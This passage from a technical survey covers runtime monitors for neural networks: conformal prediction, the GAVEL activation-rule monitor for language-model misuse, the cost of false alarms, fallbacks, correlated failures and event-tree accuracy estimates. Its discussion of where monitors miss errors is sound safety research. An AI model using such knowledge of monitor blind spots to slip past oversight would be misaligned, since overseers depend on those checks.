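Lindemann and colleagues also offer a version that bounds the altitude at each future time step. This can indicate which part of a complicated rule is at risk of being violated, but it has to divide the permitted failure rate among the steps. With 200 steps, the rate for each is $0.05/200 = 0.00025$, and a finite bound requires at least 3,999 recorded flights. They did not use this version for the car, where they had only 200 recorded drives per controller.

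Both versions fail if conditions in use differ from those in the recordings. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to shifts of limited size and reports tests in a simulator of drone swarms. For example, a shift can be measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the shift is at most 0.02 on this measure, a 95 per cent guarantee can fall to 93 per cent at worst, so calibrating for 97 per cent restores the 95 per cent guarantee. The operator has to supply the limit on the shift, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge is often not known exactly.

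### Filters and rules for language models

The most common monitors for language models are filters that classify text. An input filter checks the user's message before the model responds, and an output filter checks the response before the user sees it. Some researchers instead monitor the model's internal values, called activations, because these may reveal things that are hard to recognise from the text.

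Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) combine activations with written rules in *GAVEL*. They defined 23 simple elements of a conversation, such as making a threat, discussing taxation or asking the user to click on something. For each element, they collected a few hundred example texts, recorded the language model's activations while it revised those texts, and trained a small network to recognise the element from the activations. The rules combine these elements. For instance, the rule for tax scams raises an alarm if a conversation contains both a threat and a discussion of taxation, although either may be harmless alone.

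They tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. For each, they compared conversations that contained the misuse with 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. These are the averages with Mistral-7B, a small language model:

| Monitor | What it reads | Balanced accuracy | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Perspective | text | 55% | 2% |
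| OpenAI's moderation tool | text | 69% | under 1% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 4 | text | 93% | 3% |
| One classifier per kind of misuse | activations | 92% | 7% |
| GAVEL's rules | activations | 96% | under 1% |

The comparison's design favours GAVEL. Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote its rules for these nine kinds of misuse, while the moderation tools are general products that may not be designed to flag election propaganda. They also generated the test conversations and GAVEL's training examples with the same model, GPT-4.1. Another model, GPT-4, matched GAVEL on ordinary cases by reading the text when given a description of what to look for, so part of GAVEL's advantage seems to come from precise definitions rather than from activations. But on a subtler task, detecting self-promotion woven into medical advice, GAVEL found 73 per cent of cases and GPT-4 found 24 per cent.

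False alarms were more common in ordinary conversations from outside the study, where GAVEL flagged 0.8 per cent of one collection and 8.8 per cent of another. If one conversation in 1,000 is misuse and GAVEL catches 92 per cent of misuse, as its averages imply, then 100,000 conversations would produce 92 correct alarms, along with about 800 false ones at the lower rate or 8,800 at the higher. About one alarm in ten would be genuine at the lower rate, and about one in a hundred at the higher.

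Writing rules for every new kind of misuse could take a lot of work, so Rozenfeld and colleagues also built a tool that generates the elements, examples and rules from a description. Its rules caught 97 per cent of the political-risk cases in one outside benchmark and about 95 per cent of the hate speech in another. GAVEL's English examples also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, where GAVEL caught 86 to 98 per cent of cases in the four categories tested.

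### What the monitors need and what they cost

| Monitor | What developers must supply | What an alarm indicates | What it tends to miss | Work for each live input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and intervals | training data, access to neurons | activations unlike those in training | errors with ordinary activations | a lookup, or two comparisons per neuron |
| Softmax, entropy, energy | a threshold | an unsure network or weak logits | confident errors | almost none |
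| Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour | training data, access to neurons | activations far from those in training | errors on familiar inputs | a matrix calculation or a search |
| Loss prediction | labelled images and realistic alterations | a large predicted error | shifts unlike the alterations | one score and a short formula |
| Local robustness | the network's weights | a small change might alter the output | stable errors | about two runs of the network, or many more |
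| Model assertions | a rule, usually a tracker | outputs that contradict each other | consistent errors | little, but more with many objects |
| Conformal prediction | a rule, a predictor, recorded runs | a rule may soon be broken | failures in conditions unlike the recordings | one prediction |
| Activation rules for text | example texts, rules, access to neurons | a described combination has occurred | misuse that no rule describes | a small extra network |

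Most of these monitors add little computing time. GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B took for each token, less than 1 per cent. Methods that estimate uncertainty by running a network repeatedly take much longer. One common version needs 10 to 50 runs per input, according to Arunan J. For small devices, *TERMon* (2026) moves interval checks into hardware. It reduces the network's behaviour to eight numbers and uses a simple circuit to compare their ranges with stored patterns.

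Access to the model is often the tighter limit. A company that uses another firm's model through an online service usually receives only its outputs, so it can't use monitors that read neuron activations. It can still check text and apply assertions, but it can use softmax or energy scores only if the service returns the probabilities or logits they require.

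## What robustness is lost when checking moves to runtime

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues concede that runtime verification may be less robust than conventional testing, but they don't measure the difference. They add only that monitors still greatly reduce the harm from untested inputs.

The robustness lost when checking moves to runtime is that of the assurance, not of the network. A network is robust if disturbances such as noise or fog rarely change its answers, and a monitor does not affect this because it leaves the network's weights unchanged. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risks. These grounds are robust if they still hold when one of the assumptions behind them is wrong.

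Suppose testers ran a hospital's network on 30,000 randomly chosen, correctly labelled scans and found no errors. The hospital's confidence then depends mainly on next year's scans resembling those. If it relies on a monitor instead, more can go wrong, because it has to assume that the surrogate responds when the network is wrong, that the threshold suits its scans and that the fallback works in time. But if the hospital buys a new scanner, the test result loses its value without warning, whereas a monitor might raise an alarm.

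A developer who adds a monitor to a well-tested network keeps all the evidence from the tests. Assurance suffers mainly when developers test less because they expect the monitor to catch what they miss.

### No evidence on the day of release

In safety-critical industries, someone usually has to approve a safety case before a system goes into use. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose. The monitor's log is empty at approval. Developers can submit the monitor's results on labelled data, but they again have to assume that the data resemble the hospital's scans. Shadow deployment can fill the log before anyone relies on the network. Developers can also restrict the system to conditions they understand well, although Hodge and colleagues note that this limits where the system is useful.

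A monitor also can't reveal a fault until a live input triggers it. Suppose the network misreads scans of patients with a particular implant, who account for one scan in 100,000. A hospital that takes 50 scans a day will see such a patient once every five and a half years on average. A tester who thought of the implant could have tested for the fault in an afternoon. If 1,000 hospitals use the same network, one of them will see such a patient about every two days. But all of them will have the fault at least until the developers hear about it.

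Developers who find the fault in a test can repair it before it affects anyone. If nobody thinks to test for the implant, the tests miss the fault too, and the monitor at least has a chance to flag the scan before a doctor acts on it. But it has to flag the scan of every such patient, and because these scans look alike, a monitor that misses one will probably miss most of them.

### Missed errors and false alarms

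Let $p$ be the network's error rate, $t$ the share of its errors that trigger an alarm, and $f$ the share of its correct outputs that trigger one. Then

$$\text{silent errors} = p(1-t), \qquad \text{alarms} = pt + (1-p)f.$$

If $p$ = 1 per cent, $t$ = 90 per cent and $f$ = 5 per cent, then 100 of every 10,000 outputs are wrong, and the monitor catches 90 of them. Silent errors fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent of outputs, as they would if the network made a tenth as many errors. But the monitor also flags 495 of the 9,900 correct outputs. As a result, 5.85 per cent of inputs go to the fallback, and only about 15 per cent of the alarms are for wrong outputs.

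Whether this is a good bargain depends on what errors and fallbacks cost. Count the cost of one fallback, such as a radiologist's time for one scan, as 1, and let $L$ be the cost of a silent error. Assume for now that the fallback is always right. Without a monitor, the average cost per input is $pL$. With one, it is $p(1-t)L + pt + (1-p)f$. Sending every input to the fallback costs 1. The monitor is the cheapest of these options when

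$$1+\frac{(1-p)f}{pt} \;<\; L \;<\; 1+\frac{(1-p)(1-f)}{p(1-t)}.$$

| Network's error rate | Silent errors with monitor | Inputs sent to fallback | Alarms that are real | Range of $L$ in which the monitor is worth having |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 5.0% | 0.2% | about 560 to 95,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 5.1% | 1.8% | about 57 to 9,500 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 5.85% | 15% | 6.5 to about 940 |
| 10% | 1% | 13.5% | 67% | 1.5 to about 87 |
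| 30% | 3% | 30.5% | 89% | 1.1 to about 23 |

If a radiologist's reading costs €50 and the network's error rate is 1 per cent, the monitor is worth having when a silent error costs between about €325 and €47,000. Below that range, the hospital would do better to accept the errors. Above it, the silent errors that remain on 0.1 per cent of scans cost too much, and radiologists should read every scan. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) mentions the extreme case of a monitor so strict that every input triggers a warning, which makes the network safe but useless.

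The table keeps $t$ and $f$ fixed, which is optimistic because fog or a new scanner raises the error rate and usually changes $t$ and $f$ too.

With weaker monitors, the range for $L$ can almost disappear. The same calculation gives only 4.2 to 5.6 for the three monitors that Dario and colleagues combined on runway images. A silent error during a landing is presumably far more than 5.6 times as bad as a fallback, so on these figures the pilot should ignore the network. The calculation is harsh because it treats each image separately, while a real landing system would combine many.

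Calculations like this also treat all errors alike, so a pedestrian missed on a distant pavement counts the same as one missed in front of the car. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) criticises existing monitors for looking for wrong predictions rather than violations of the whole system's safety.

A false alarm can do much more harm than wasting a radiologist's time. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines a monitor's safety gain as the difference it makes to the safety of the whole system, on a scale from −1 to 1, so a harmful monitor scores below zero. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), Littlewood and Rushby describe a case where an alarm made a dangerous situation worse. On 12 May 1997, an Airbus A300, American Airlines Flight 903, stalled several times in succession.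 Its monitoring system was designed to reset a data bus if the bus reported a roll faster than 40 degrees per second, because a roll that fast was considered physically implausible and therefore a sign that the bus had failed. The reset blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor had applied its rule correctly, but the rule was a poor indicator of a failed bus, since the bus was working and the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

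### Delay and computing cost

Unlike a test, which runs once, a monitor uses computing time on every input. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) therefore measures this overhead along with detection performance. Most of the monitors described earlier add little overhead, so it matters mainly in systems with strict time limits.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues point out that developers of such systems may have to shrink the network to make room for the monitor. Suppose this raises the error rate from 1 to 1.5 per cent. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of errors reduces silent errors to 0.15 per cent, but one that catches only 30 per cent leaves 1.05 per cent, slightly more than the larger network's 1 per cent without a monitor.

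The order of the checks can save time. Dario and colleagues run the design-domain and out-of-distribution monitors before the network, so the network never processes an image that either monitor rejects. The model-scope monitor cannot run first because it reads values that the network computes.

### What happens after an alarm

The earlier calculation assumed that the fallback was always right. In the example with a 1 per cent error rate, the network is wrong on about 15 per cent of the inputs that the monitor flags, so a fallback that is wrong on more than 15 per cent of them is worse than ignoring the alarms. Errors that the monitor misses already affect 0.1 per cent of all inputs, and a fallback that is wrong on 2 per cent of flagged inputs adds about 0.12 percentage points, which more than doubles the total error rate.

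Engineers often arrange fallbacks according to the Simplex architecture, which comes from control software. It has three parts:

- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can prove safe
- a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified
- a decision module that switches to the simple controller when necessary

The decision module has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. For example, the simple controller in a car might only brake. At speed $v$, with a switching delay $T$ and deceleration $a$, the car needs a distance of

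$$d = vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 100 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s², that is $14 + 64 = 78$ metres. A decision module that waits until an obstacle is 60 metres away causes a collision even though the brakes work perfectly.

This arrangement depends on a reliable distance measurement. If a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, the decision module needs an independent source such as radar. Otherwise, a network that misses the obstacle also prevents the switch.

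*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) applies a similar design to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway while taxiing. A network uses images from cameras on the wings to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A NASA monitor called R2U2 checks rules in temporal logic, typically once or ten times a second. One rule triggers an alarm if the heading error stays above 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. R2U2 can then operate a switch that disconnects the network. The aircraft could, for example, fall back on dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and direction, or stop and contact a remote operator.

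The researchers set the monitor's limit on distance from the centre line through testing before use, simulating runs from many starting positions. With a limit of 30 feet, almost every run broke the rule, and with 40 feet, about half did. A much larger limit would let nearly every run pass, including some in which the aircraft left the runway. The design also allows R2U2 to read redundant sensors. Without these, dirt on a camera lens could make the network report a heading error of zero, and the monitor would detect no violation.

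A taxiing aircraft can stop and a nuclear reactor can shut down, but an aircraft in flight has no equally simple safe state. Littlewood and Rushby note that an alarm only turns a malfunction into a loss of function, and some larger system must compensate. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022) states that safety engineering usually relies on a human operator as the last fallback, as with current autopilots.

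People can review only a limited number of cases, though, and more cases need review when conditions deteriorate. A hospital that processes 200 scans a day would send about 12 of them to radiologists if the network's error rate were 1 per cent. If a faulty scanner raised that rate to 30 per cent, the hospital would send 61.

Where no safe fallback exists, it is often best to limit when the network may act. An airline could use a landing network only while the aircraft is high enough to abandon the approach. Hodge and colleagues describe a newer tool called FORTRESS, which uses large pretrained models to generate fallback plans for a robot during operation. It treats a plan as safe if it doesn't come close to a known failure state, so it offers no protection from unknown failures. If the operator has neither a fallback nor a way to limit the network's use, an alarm can help improve later versions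 but can't protect the person at risk now.

### When the network and the monitor fail together

The 90 per cent detection rate in the example is an average over the errors in a test set. The rate for a particular kind of error can be far lower, especially if the monitor and the network learned from the same data.

Suppose annotators labelled every electric scooter in the training images as a bicycle, and the network learns to classify scooters as bicycles. Developers then build an interval monitor from the training images that the network classified "correctly". These include the scooters, because the network's outputs match the labels. In use, the network misclassifies every scooter and the monitor accepts each of these errors.

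The effect can be large even without wrong labels. Suppose a second network serves as the monitor. Both networks answer the question "is there a pedestrian?", and the system raises an alarm when they disagree. An error is then silent only if both are wrong. Each network is wrong on about 1 per cent of images, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.01 per cent. But suppose most errors occur on a few difficult images:

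| Images | Share of all images | Each network wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Difficult, such as fog at night | 2% | 45% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 1.0% | 0.41% |

The second network catches 59 per cent of the first one's errors, whereas the independence assumption predicts 99 per cent. Silent errors are therefore about 40 times as common as predicted.

Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula. Let $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ be the probabilities that systems $A$ and $B$ fail on input $x$, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be their averages over all inputs. Then

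$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

In the pedestrian example, the product is 0.0001 and the covariance is about 0.0040. Engineers can't calculate the covariance from the two error rates, and they rarely have a good way to estimate it. Littlewood and Rushby still think it unfair to dismiss diverse systems because of this. Experiments have shown that using two different programs can help considerably on average, and in the example the second network more than halves the number of silent errors.

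Developers can try to reduce the covariance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that monitoring ideally be decorrelated from training techniques, because its main purpose is to catch failures that training did not remove. The paper also warns that the development process can make a monitor less useful. For instance, if developers keep adjusting a network until its monitor stops raising alarms, the remaining errors will tend to be those the monitor can't detect.

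### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance when the second system is very simple. They based their approach on the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults, and it was instead allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. Either could shut down the reactor.

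They call the simple system "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it never fails critically on any demand, however long it runs. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex system $A$ fails on a random demand and $p_B$ the probability that the simple system $B$ is not perfect. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Both systems have to fail for the reactor to stay on, and $B$ can fail only if it is imperfect.
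2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect $B$ fails every time $A$ fails.
3. Whether $B$ is imperfect is a fixed fact about $B$, so it gives no information about whether $A$ will fail on this particular demand.

The probability that both fail is therefore at most

$$p_A \times p_B.$$

The multiplication is valid here because $p_B$ is the probability that $B$ contains a fault, not the rate at which it fails. Two systems can both be prone to fail on the same difficult demand, but whether $B$ contains a fault does not depend on the demand.

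Assessors don't know the exact values of $p_A$ and $p_B$, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If $A$ fails in a test, for example, they may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both systems. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability $C$ for flaws that affect both. With $P_A$ and $P_B$ as the assessors' estimates when no such flaw exists, the bound becomes

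$$C + (1-C)\,P_A\,P_B.$$

They consider $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$ plausible for a well-designed system, which gives a total of about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. If better components reduced $P_A$ and $P_B$ to $10^{-4}$ each, their product would fall from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-8}$, but the total would only halve, to about $10^{-5}$, because $C$ would stay the same.

Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, avoid $C$ by using confidence levels. If assessors are 95 per cent sure that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90 per cent sure that $p_B$ is below $10^{-4}$, they can multiply the two limits and add the two doubts (5 and 10 per cent) to be at least 85 per cent sure that the combined failure probability is below $10^{-8}$.

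An incident from February 2005 shows how a shared flaw can arise. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one rated healthier sent the commands, but a fault in it kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored the distribution of fuel between the tanks, which should have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

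They also adapt the formula for a monitor that continuously checks another system. The rate of undetected failures is then at most the main system's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus a term for failures through shared parts such as sensors. If the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the first term is a thousandth of the main system's failure rate.

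This result is hard to apply to neural networks. Engineers can't claim that a second network is perfect. The code of an interval monitor might be perfect, since it only compares numbers, but that would only mean it correctly applies the rule "raise an alarm if a neuron leaves its range". It would still miss many of the network's errors, because they occur with every neuron in range. Littlewood and Rushby insist on this distinction. How well a rule indicates the event of interest varies from case to case, so engineers have to measure it as a reliability and can't multiply it in as a probability of perfection. The landing cone check in the runway experiment is simple enough that engineers could claim its code is perfect, but it caught only 23 per cent of the network's errors.

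### Testing the monitor

If a network needs a monitor because its tests are inadequate, the monitor seems to need another monitor for the same reason. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues reply that monitors are easier to test than networks.

Developers have to establish that the monitor's code applies the criterion correctly and that the criterion catches the network's errors. The code is usually short, and for rules in temporal logic, Littlewood and Rushby note that runtime verification tools can generate a provably correct monitor automatically. A second monitor is then unnecessary for checking the code, but developers still have to validate the criterion.

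Measuring how many errors the criterion catches is no easier than testing the network, and it gets harder as the network improves. To measure a detection rate of about 90 per cent to within 3 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence, developers need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} \approx 384$$

errors. A network with an error rate of 1 per cent makes that many on about 38,000 labelled inputs. At an error rate of 0.01 per cent, developers would have to label 3.8 million. False alarms are much easier to measure, because correct outputs are plentiful.

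Artificially altered images are cheaper, but Hodge and colleagues warn that the measured performance of out-of-distribution detectors depends heavily on which unfamiliar samples testers choose. They found only limited work on verifying such detectors for safety-critical uses. They also describe a trade-off in which a detector sensitive enough to notice a subtle change in an image's content tends to react to harmless noise as well.

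### What aviation and automotive guidance requires

Littlewood and Rushby explain where aviation's target of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about $10^7$ hours. If ten systems each have ten ways to cause a catastrophe, and none should occur in the fleet's lifetime, each may occur at most about once in $10^9$ hours.

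Testing alone can't demonstrate such a rate, and ARP4754, a guideline for developing aircraft systems, recommends monitors as one way to reach the necessary dependability. In the edition that Littlewood and Rushby discuss, a system that needs Level A, the highest level of assurance, can consist of a main channel developed to the less demanding Level C and a monitor developed to Level A. The monitor therefore needs stronger evidence than the software it checks. The standard ASTM F3269 defines an architecture for runtime assurance, and He and colleagues modelled their taxiing system on it.

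The rules for neural networks are less settled. In 2022, He and colleagues wrote that the aircraft software standard DO-178C and the car standard ISO 26262 require rigorous verification, but that standards for learned components were still under development. The same year, Rueß named both standards as examples of a practice limited to deterministic systems in well-defined conditions. In April 2026, Dario and colleagues still described the standards for machine learning as evolving. They report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to specify an operational design domain and collect training data that represent it, and that it stresses the need to detect out-of-distribution inputs during operation.

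Hodge and colleagues' process for autonomous systems, including cars, requires both tests and monitors. Independent testers must verify the network before release, using data it was not trained on. The developers then prepare monitors and an update strategy, which specifies the immediate response to each kind of alert and how to correct the underlying problem. When a monitor shows that conditions have changed, the developers must revise the safety case as well as the network.

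In the same review, Hodge and colleagues consider two common ways of estimating a network's uncertainty inadequate for most safety-critical uses at runtime. One compares the answers of several networks, and the other runs a single network repeatedly with random neurons switched off. They would accept these methods only for verification before release and for systems with low safety requirements. For now, a Level A monitor of the kind ARP4754 describes would probably have to check written rules.

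## Estimating accuracy in use from monitor verdicts

A monitor that often misjudges single inputs can still be useful when an operator counts its verdicts. If alarms become more common over a thousand inputs, unfamiliar inputs have probably become more common too, and the operator can estimate how much the network's accuracy has fallen. A test set can't provide this estimate because its mix of inputs doesn't change with conditions.

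*Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) turns this idea into a method that needs no labels during use. The method uses an event tree, a diagram engineers use in probabilistic risk assessments of nuclear plants and aircraft.

### The event tree

An event tree starts with something that may or may not happen and branches into the possible consequences, with a probability on each branch. Here the tree starts with whether an input comes from the familiar distribution or a shifted one. Each branch then divides according to whether the network is right or wrong. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch and adding the two results for "right" gives the network's accuracy:

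$$a = (1-s)\,a_{\text{in}} + s\,a_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $s$ is the shift rate, the share of inputs that come from a shifted distribution. The accuracy is $a_{\text{in}}$ on familiar inputs and $a_{\text{out}}$ on shifted ones. Developers measure both accuracies before release. To measure $a_{\text{out}}$, they need a labelled calibration set of shifted images, which they can make by adding noise to ordinary images if they have no real shifted images. During use, the operator only has to estimate $s$.

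Wiesbrock's calculation for dogs and cats had the same form, but he took the proportions from official statistics. In the event tree, the proportions come from the monitor, so the operator can update them continuously.

### Correcting the alarm rate

The share of inputs that trigger an alarm is not the shift rate, because the monitor misses some shifted inputs and raises false alarms on some familiar ones. Let TPR be the share of shifted inputs that trigger an alarm and TNR the share of familiar inputs that don't. The expected alarm rate is then

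$$q = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot s + (1-\mathrm{TNR})(1-s) = (1-\mathrm{TNR}) + s\,(\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR}-1),$$

and solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{q-(1-\mathrm{TNR})}{\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR}-1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Epidemiologists use it to work out how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes.

One of the networks that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues trained identifies animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Its accuracy was 0.91 on familiar images and 0.31 on shifted ones. Suppose the monitor has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.88, and it raises 276 alarms in the last 1,000 images. Then

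$$s = \frac{0.276-0.12}{0.90+0.88-1} = \frac{0.156}{0.78} = 0.20,$$

$$a = 0.80\times 0.91 + 0.20\times 0.31 \approx 0.79.$$

The alarm counts are consistent with this. With 200 shifted images and 800 familiar ones, the monitor raises 180 correct alarms and 96 false ones. About a third of the alarms are false, but they don't distort the estimate as long as the operator knows how many to expect. An operator who treated the alarm rate as the shift rate would estimate an accuracy of 0.74.

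Chance also affects the alarm rate, which has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points over 1,000 independent images. Dividing by 0.78 raises this to 1.8 points for the estimated shift rate, and multiplying by the accuracy difference of 0.60 gives 1.1 points for the estimated accuracy. The 95 per cent margin for accuracy is therefore about 2 points either way, if the operator knows TPR, TNR and the two accuracies exactly.

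A weak detector makes the estimate much less precise. If TPR and TNR add up to only 1.22, the operator divides by 0.22, and the same 1.4 points become 6.4 points in the shift rate. If they add up to 1, the detector raises alarms equally often on familiar and shifted inputs, so its alarm rate gives no information about the shift rate. The formula can also give a negative shift rate, which happens in the example when fewer than 12 per cent of images trigger an alarm. A negative result is best read as no sign of a shift.

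The operator must also choose how many recent verdicts to count. Suppose the shift rate jumps from 0 to 0.20. After 500 more images, half of a 1,000-verdict window still predates the change, so the estimate is about 0.85 although the accuracy has fallen to 0.79. A window of 100 would contain only verdicts from after the change, but its margin of error is about 7 points either way. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend a short window where the system must stop as soon as the risk becomes too high, and a long one for judging whether the system is worth using. They also advise a pilot study, because the estimate is unreliable until the first window is full.

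### How close the estimates came

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the method on four classification data sets and a collection of polyp images. They trained one network for each and tried six detectors of unfamiliar data. Four were the entropy, energy, maximum softmax and nearest-neighbour scores. The other two were GradNorm, which measures how strongly the entropy responds to changes in the network's weights, and typicality, which uses a second network's estimate of how probable an image is.

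| Data set | Accuracy on familiar test images | Accuracy on shifted images | Best detector | Its balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCT (wildlife cameras) | 0.91 | 0.31 | nearest neighbour | 0.89 |
| NICO++ (objects in different surroundings) | 0.94 | 0.24 to 0.27 | maximum softmax | 0.90 |
| Office-31 (objects taken with different cameras) | 0.39 | 0.05 | typicality | 0.89 |
| Office-Home (objects in different picture styles) | 0.40 | 0.11 to 0.30 | GradNorm | 0.61 |
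| Polyps (images from different hospitals) | 0.87 | 0.33 to 0.74 | nearest neighbour | 0.75 |

For polyps, an output counted as right if its overlap with the correct outline was more than half of the total area the two covered. The networks for the two Office data sets performed poorly even without a shift. The Office-Home network, for example, was right on 98 per cent of its training images but only 40 per cent of new images in the same style.

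No detector did well on every data set. Typicality reached 0.89 on Office-31 but no more than 0.57 on any other. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues used the best detector for each data set, which they could identify only because they had the shifted images. An operator who doesn't know which shifts to expect may choose a worse one, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

To simulate use, they built streams of images, replaced a chosen share with shifted ones and compared the estimated accuracy with the actual accuracy. As a baseline, they used the accuracy on familiar validation images regardless of what the stream contained, as developers do when they quote a test result. The event tree's estimates were typically off by 0.01 to 0.1, although the preprint gives slightly different ranges in different places.

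When few images were shifted, the event tree's estimate was usually no better than the baseline, because the validation images represented the stream well. It was often at least ten times as accurate as the baseline when more images were shifted. For example, if half the wildlife images are shifted, the network's accuracy is about 0.61, so the baseline estimate of 0.87 is off by 0.26.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also simulated detectors with chosen error rates to find out how accurate a detector has to be. Detectors with a balanced accuracy above about 0.75 usually estimated the shift rate to within 0.1. For the wildlife network, an error of 0.1 in the shift rate changes the estimated accuracy by 0.06. The best polyp detector only just reaches 0.75, and the best Office-Home detector falls well short.

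Many of the experiments evaluated images in batches of 8 to 64 and counted a batch as correct if its accuracy reached the level that all but the worst 1 per cent of validation batches met. These experiments therefore estimate the share of batches that reach this level, not the share of images the network gets right.

### Where the assumptions fail

The correction is valid only if the detector's error rates stay constant. Suppose the wildlife cameras encounter a new kind of shift for which the TPR is 0.50 instead of 0.90. With 20 per cent of images shifted, the alarm rate is

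$$0.50\times 0.20 + 0.12\times 0.80 = 0.196.$$

From this, the formula estimates a shift rate of 0.10 and an accuracy of 0.85. The actual accuracy is 0.79 if the network handles the new shift as well as it handled the old ones. Shifts that the detector misses make the estimated accuracy too high, which is more dangerous than an estimate that is too low. In the experiments, the detectors' error rates carried over well to other shifts on the wildlife and NICO++ images, moderately well on polyps and badly on Office-Home.

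Some changes, such as the swapped digit labels in the experiment by Guerriero and colleagues, don't alter the inputs. A detector of unfamiliar images would have found nothing unusual there, so the event tree would still have given the old accuracy.

The method also relies on new shifts being about as harmful as those in the calibration set. The polyp images show how far wrong this can go. The network was right on 74 per cent of images from one outside collection, EndoCV2020, and 33 per cent of those from another, Etis-Larib. Suppose developers calibrate on EndoCV2020 and half the images in use then resemble Etis-Larib. Even with a perfect detector, the estimate is

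$$0.5\times 0.87 + 0.5\times 0.74 \approx 0.81,$$

while the actual accuracy is 0.60.

On Office-Home, the event tree can estimate accuracy less well than a baseline that ignores the shift. The network's accuracy was 0.11 on clip art and 0.30 on product pictures. If developers calibrate on clip art and the network then receives only product pictures, the event tree estimates 0.11 even with a perfect detector, which is 0.19 too low. The baseline estimate of 0.39 is only 0.09 too high. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest giving the tree more branches, one for each range of expected accuracy, but they have not tested this.

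Most of their results also depend on each batch being either entirely familiar or entirely shifted. This condition is reasonable for video, where neighbouring frames come from the same scene, but not for an online service that processes requests from many users together. With mixed batches, the errors were much larger, and judging images one at a time worked better. With uniform batches, increasing the batch size reduced the errors on the wildlife and NICO++ images but increased them on Office-Home.

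### Adding costs to the tree

An operator who knows what each outcome costs can use the same tree to estimate the average cost per input. For the polyp network, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues added a layer for the detector's verdict, with a doctor examining the image by hand after each alarm. They based the costs loosely on US figures and offer them as an illustration:

| Outcome | Cost per patient |
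|---|---|
| Network finds the polyp, no alarm | $635 |
| Alarm, and the network would have been wrong | $1,905 |
| Alarm, and the network would have been right | $1,955 |
| Network misses the polyp, no alarm | $6,735 |

Every patient has a $635 endoscopy, and a missed polyp adds a lifetime cost of $6,100. Manual examination costs $1,955 in total because doctors miss polyps too, and that total implies that they miss about 22 per cent. When the network would have been wrong, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues subtract $50 because the image is useful for training.

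The simulation set the highest tolerable cost at about $1,925, the cost of examining every patient by hand. The network exceeded this limit once the shift rate passed about 0.4 without a detector, but only at about 0.9 with one. Improving the detector reduced the estimated cost more than an equal improvement in the network's accuracy did.

The limit of 0.4 is less solid than it looks. Without a detector, the network is cheaper than manual examination if

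$$635 + 6100\,(1-a) < 1925,$$

which requires an accuracy above about 0.79. Starting from 0.87 on familiar images, the accuracy falls below that level at a shift rate of 0.15 if the shifted images resemble Etis-Larib, but only at 0.63 if they resemble EndoCV2020. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues themselves found that the tree significantly underestimated the cost of the network without a detector when shifts were common.

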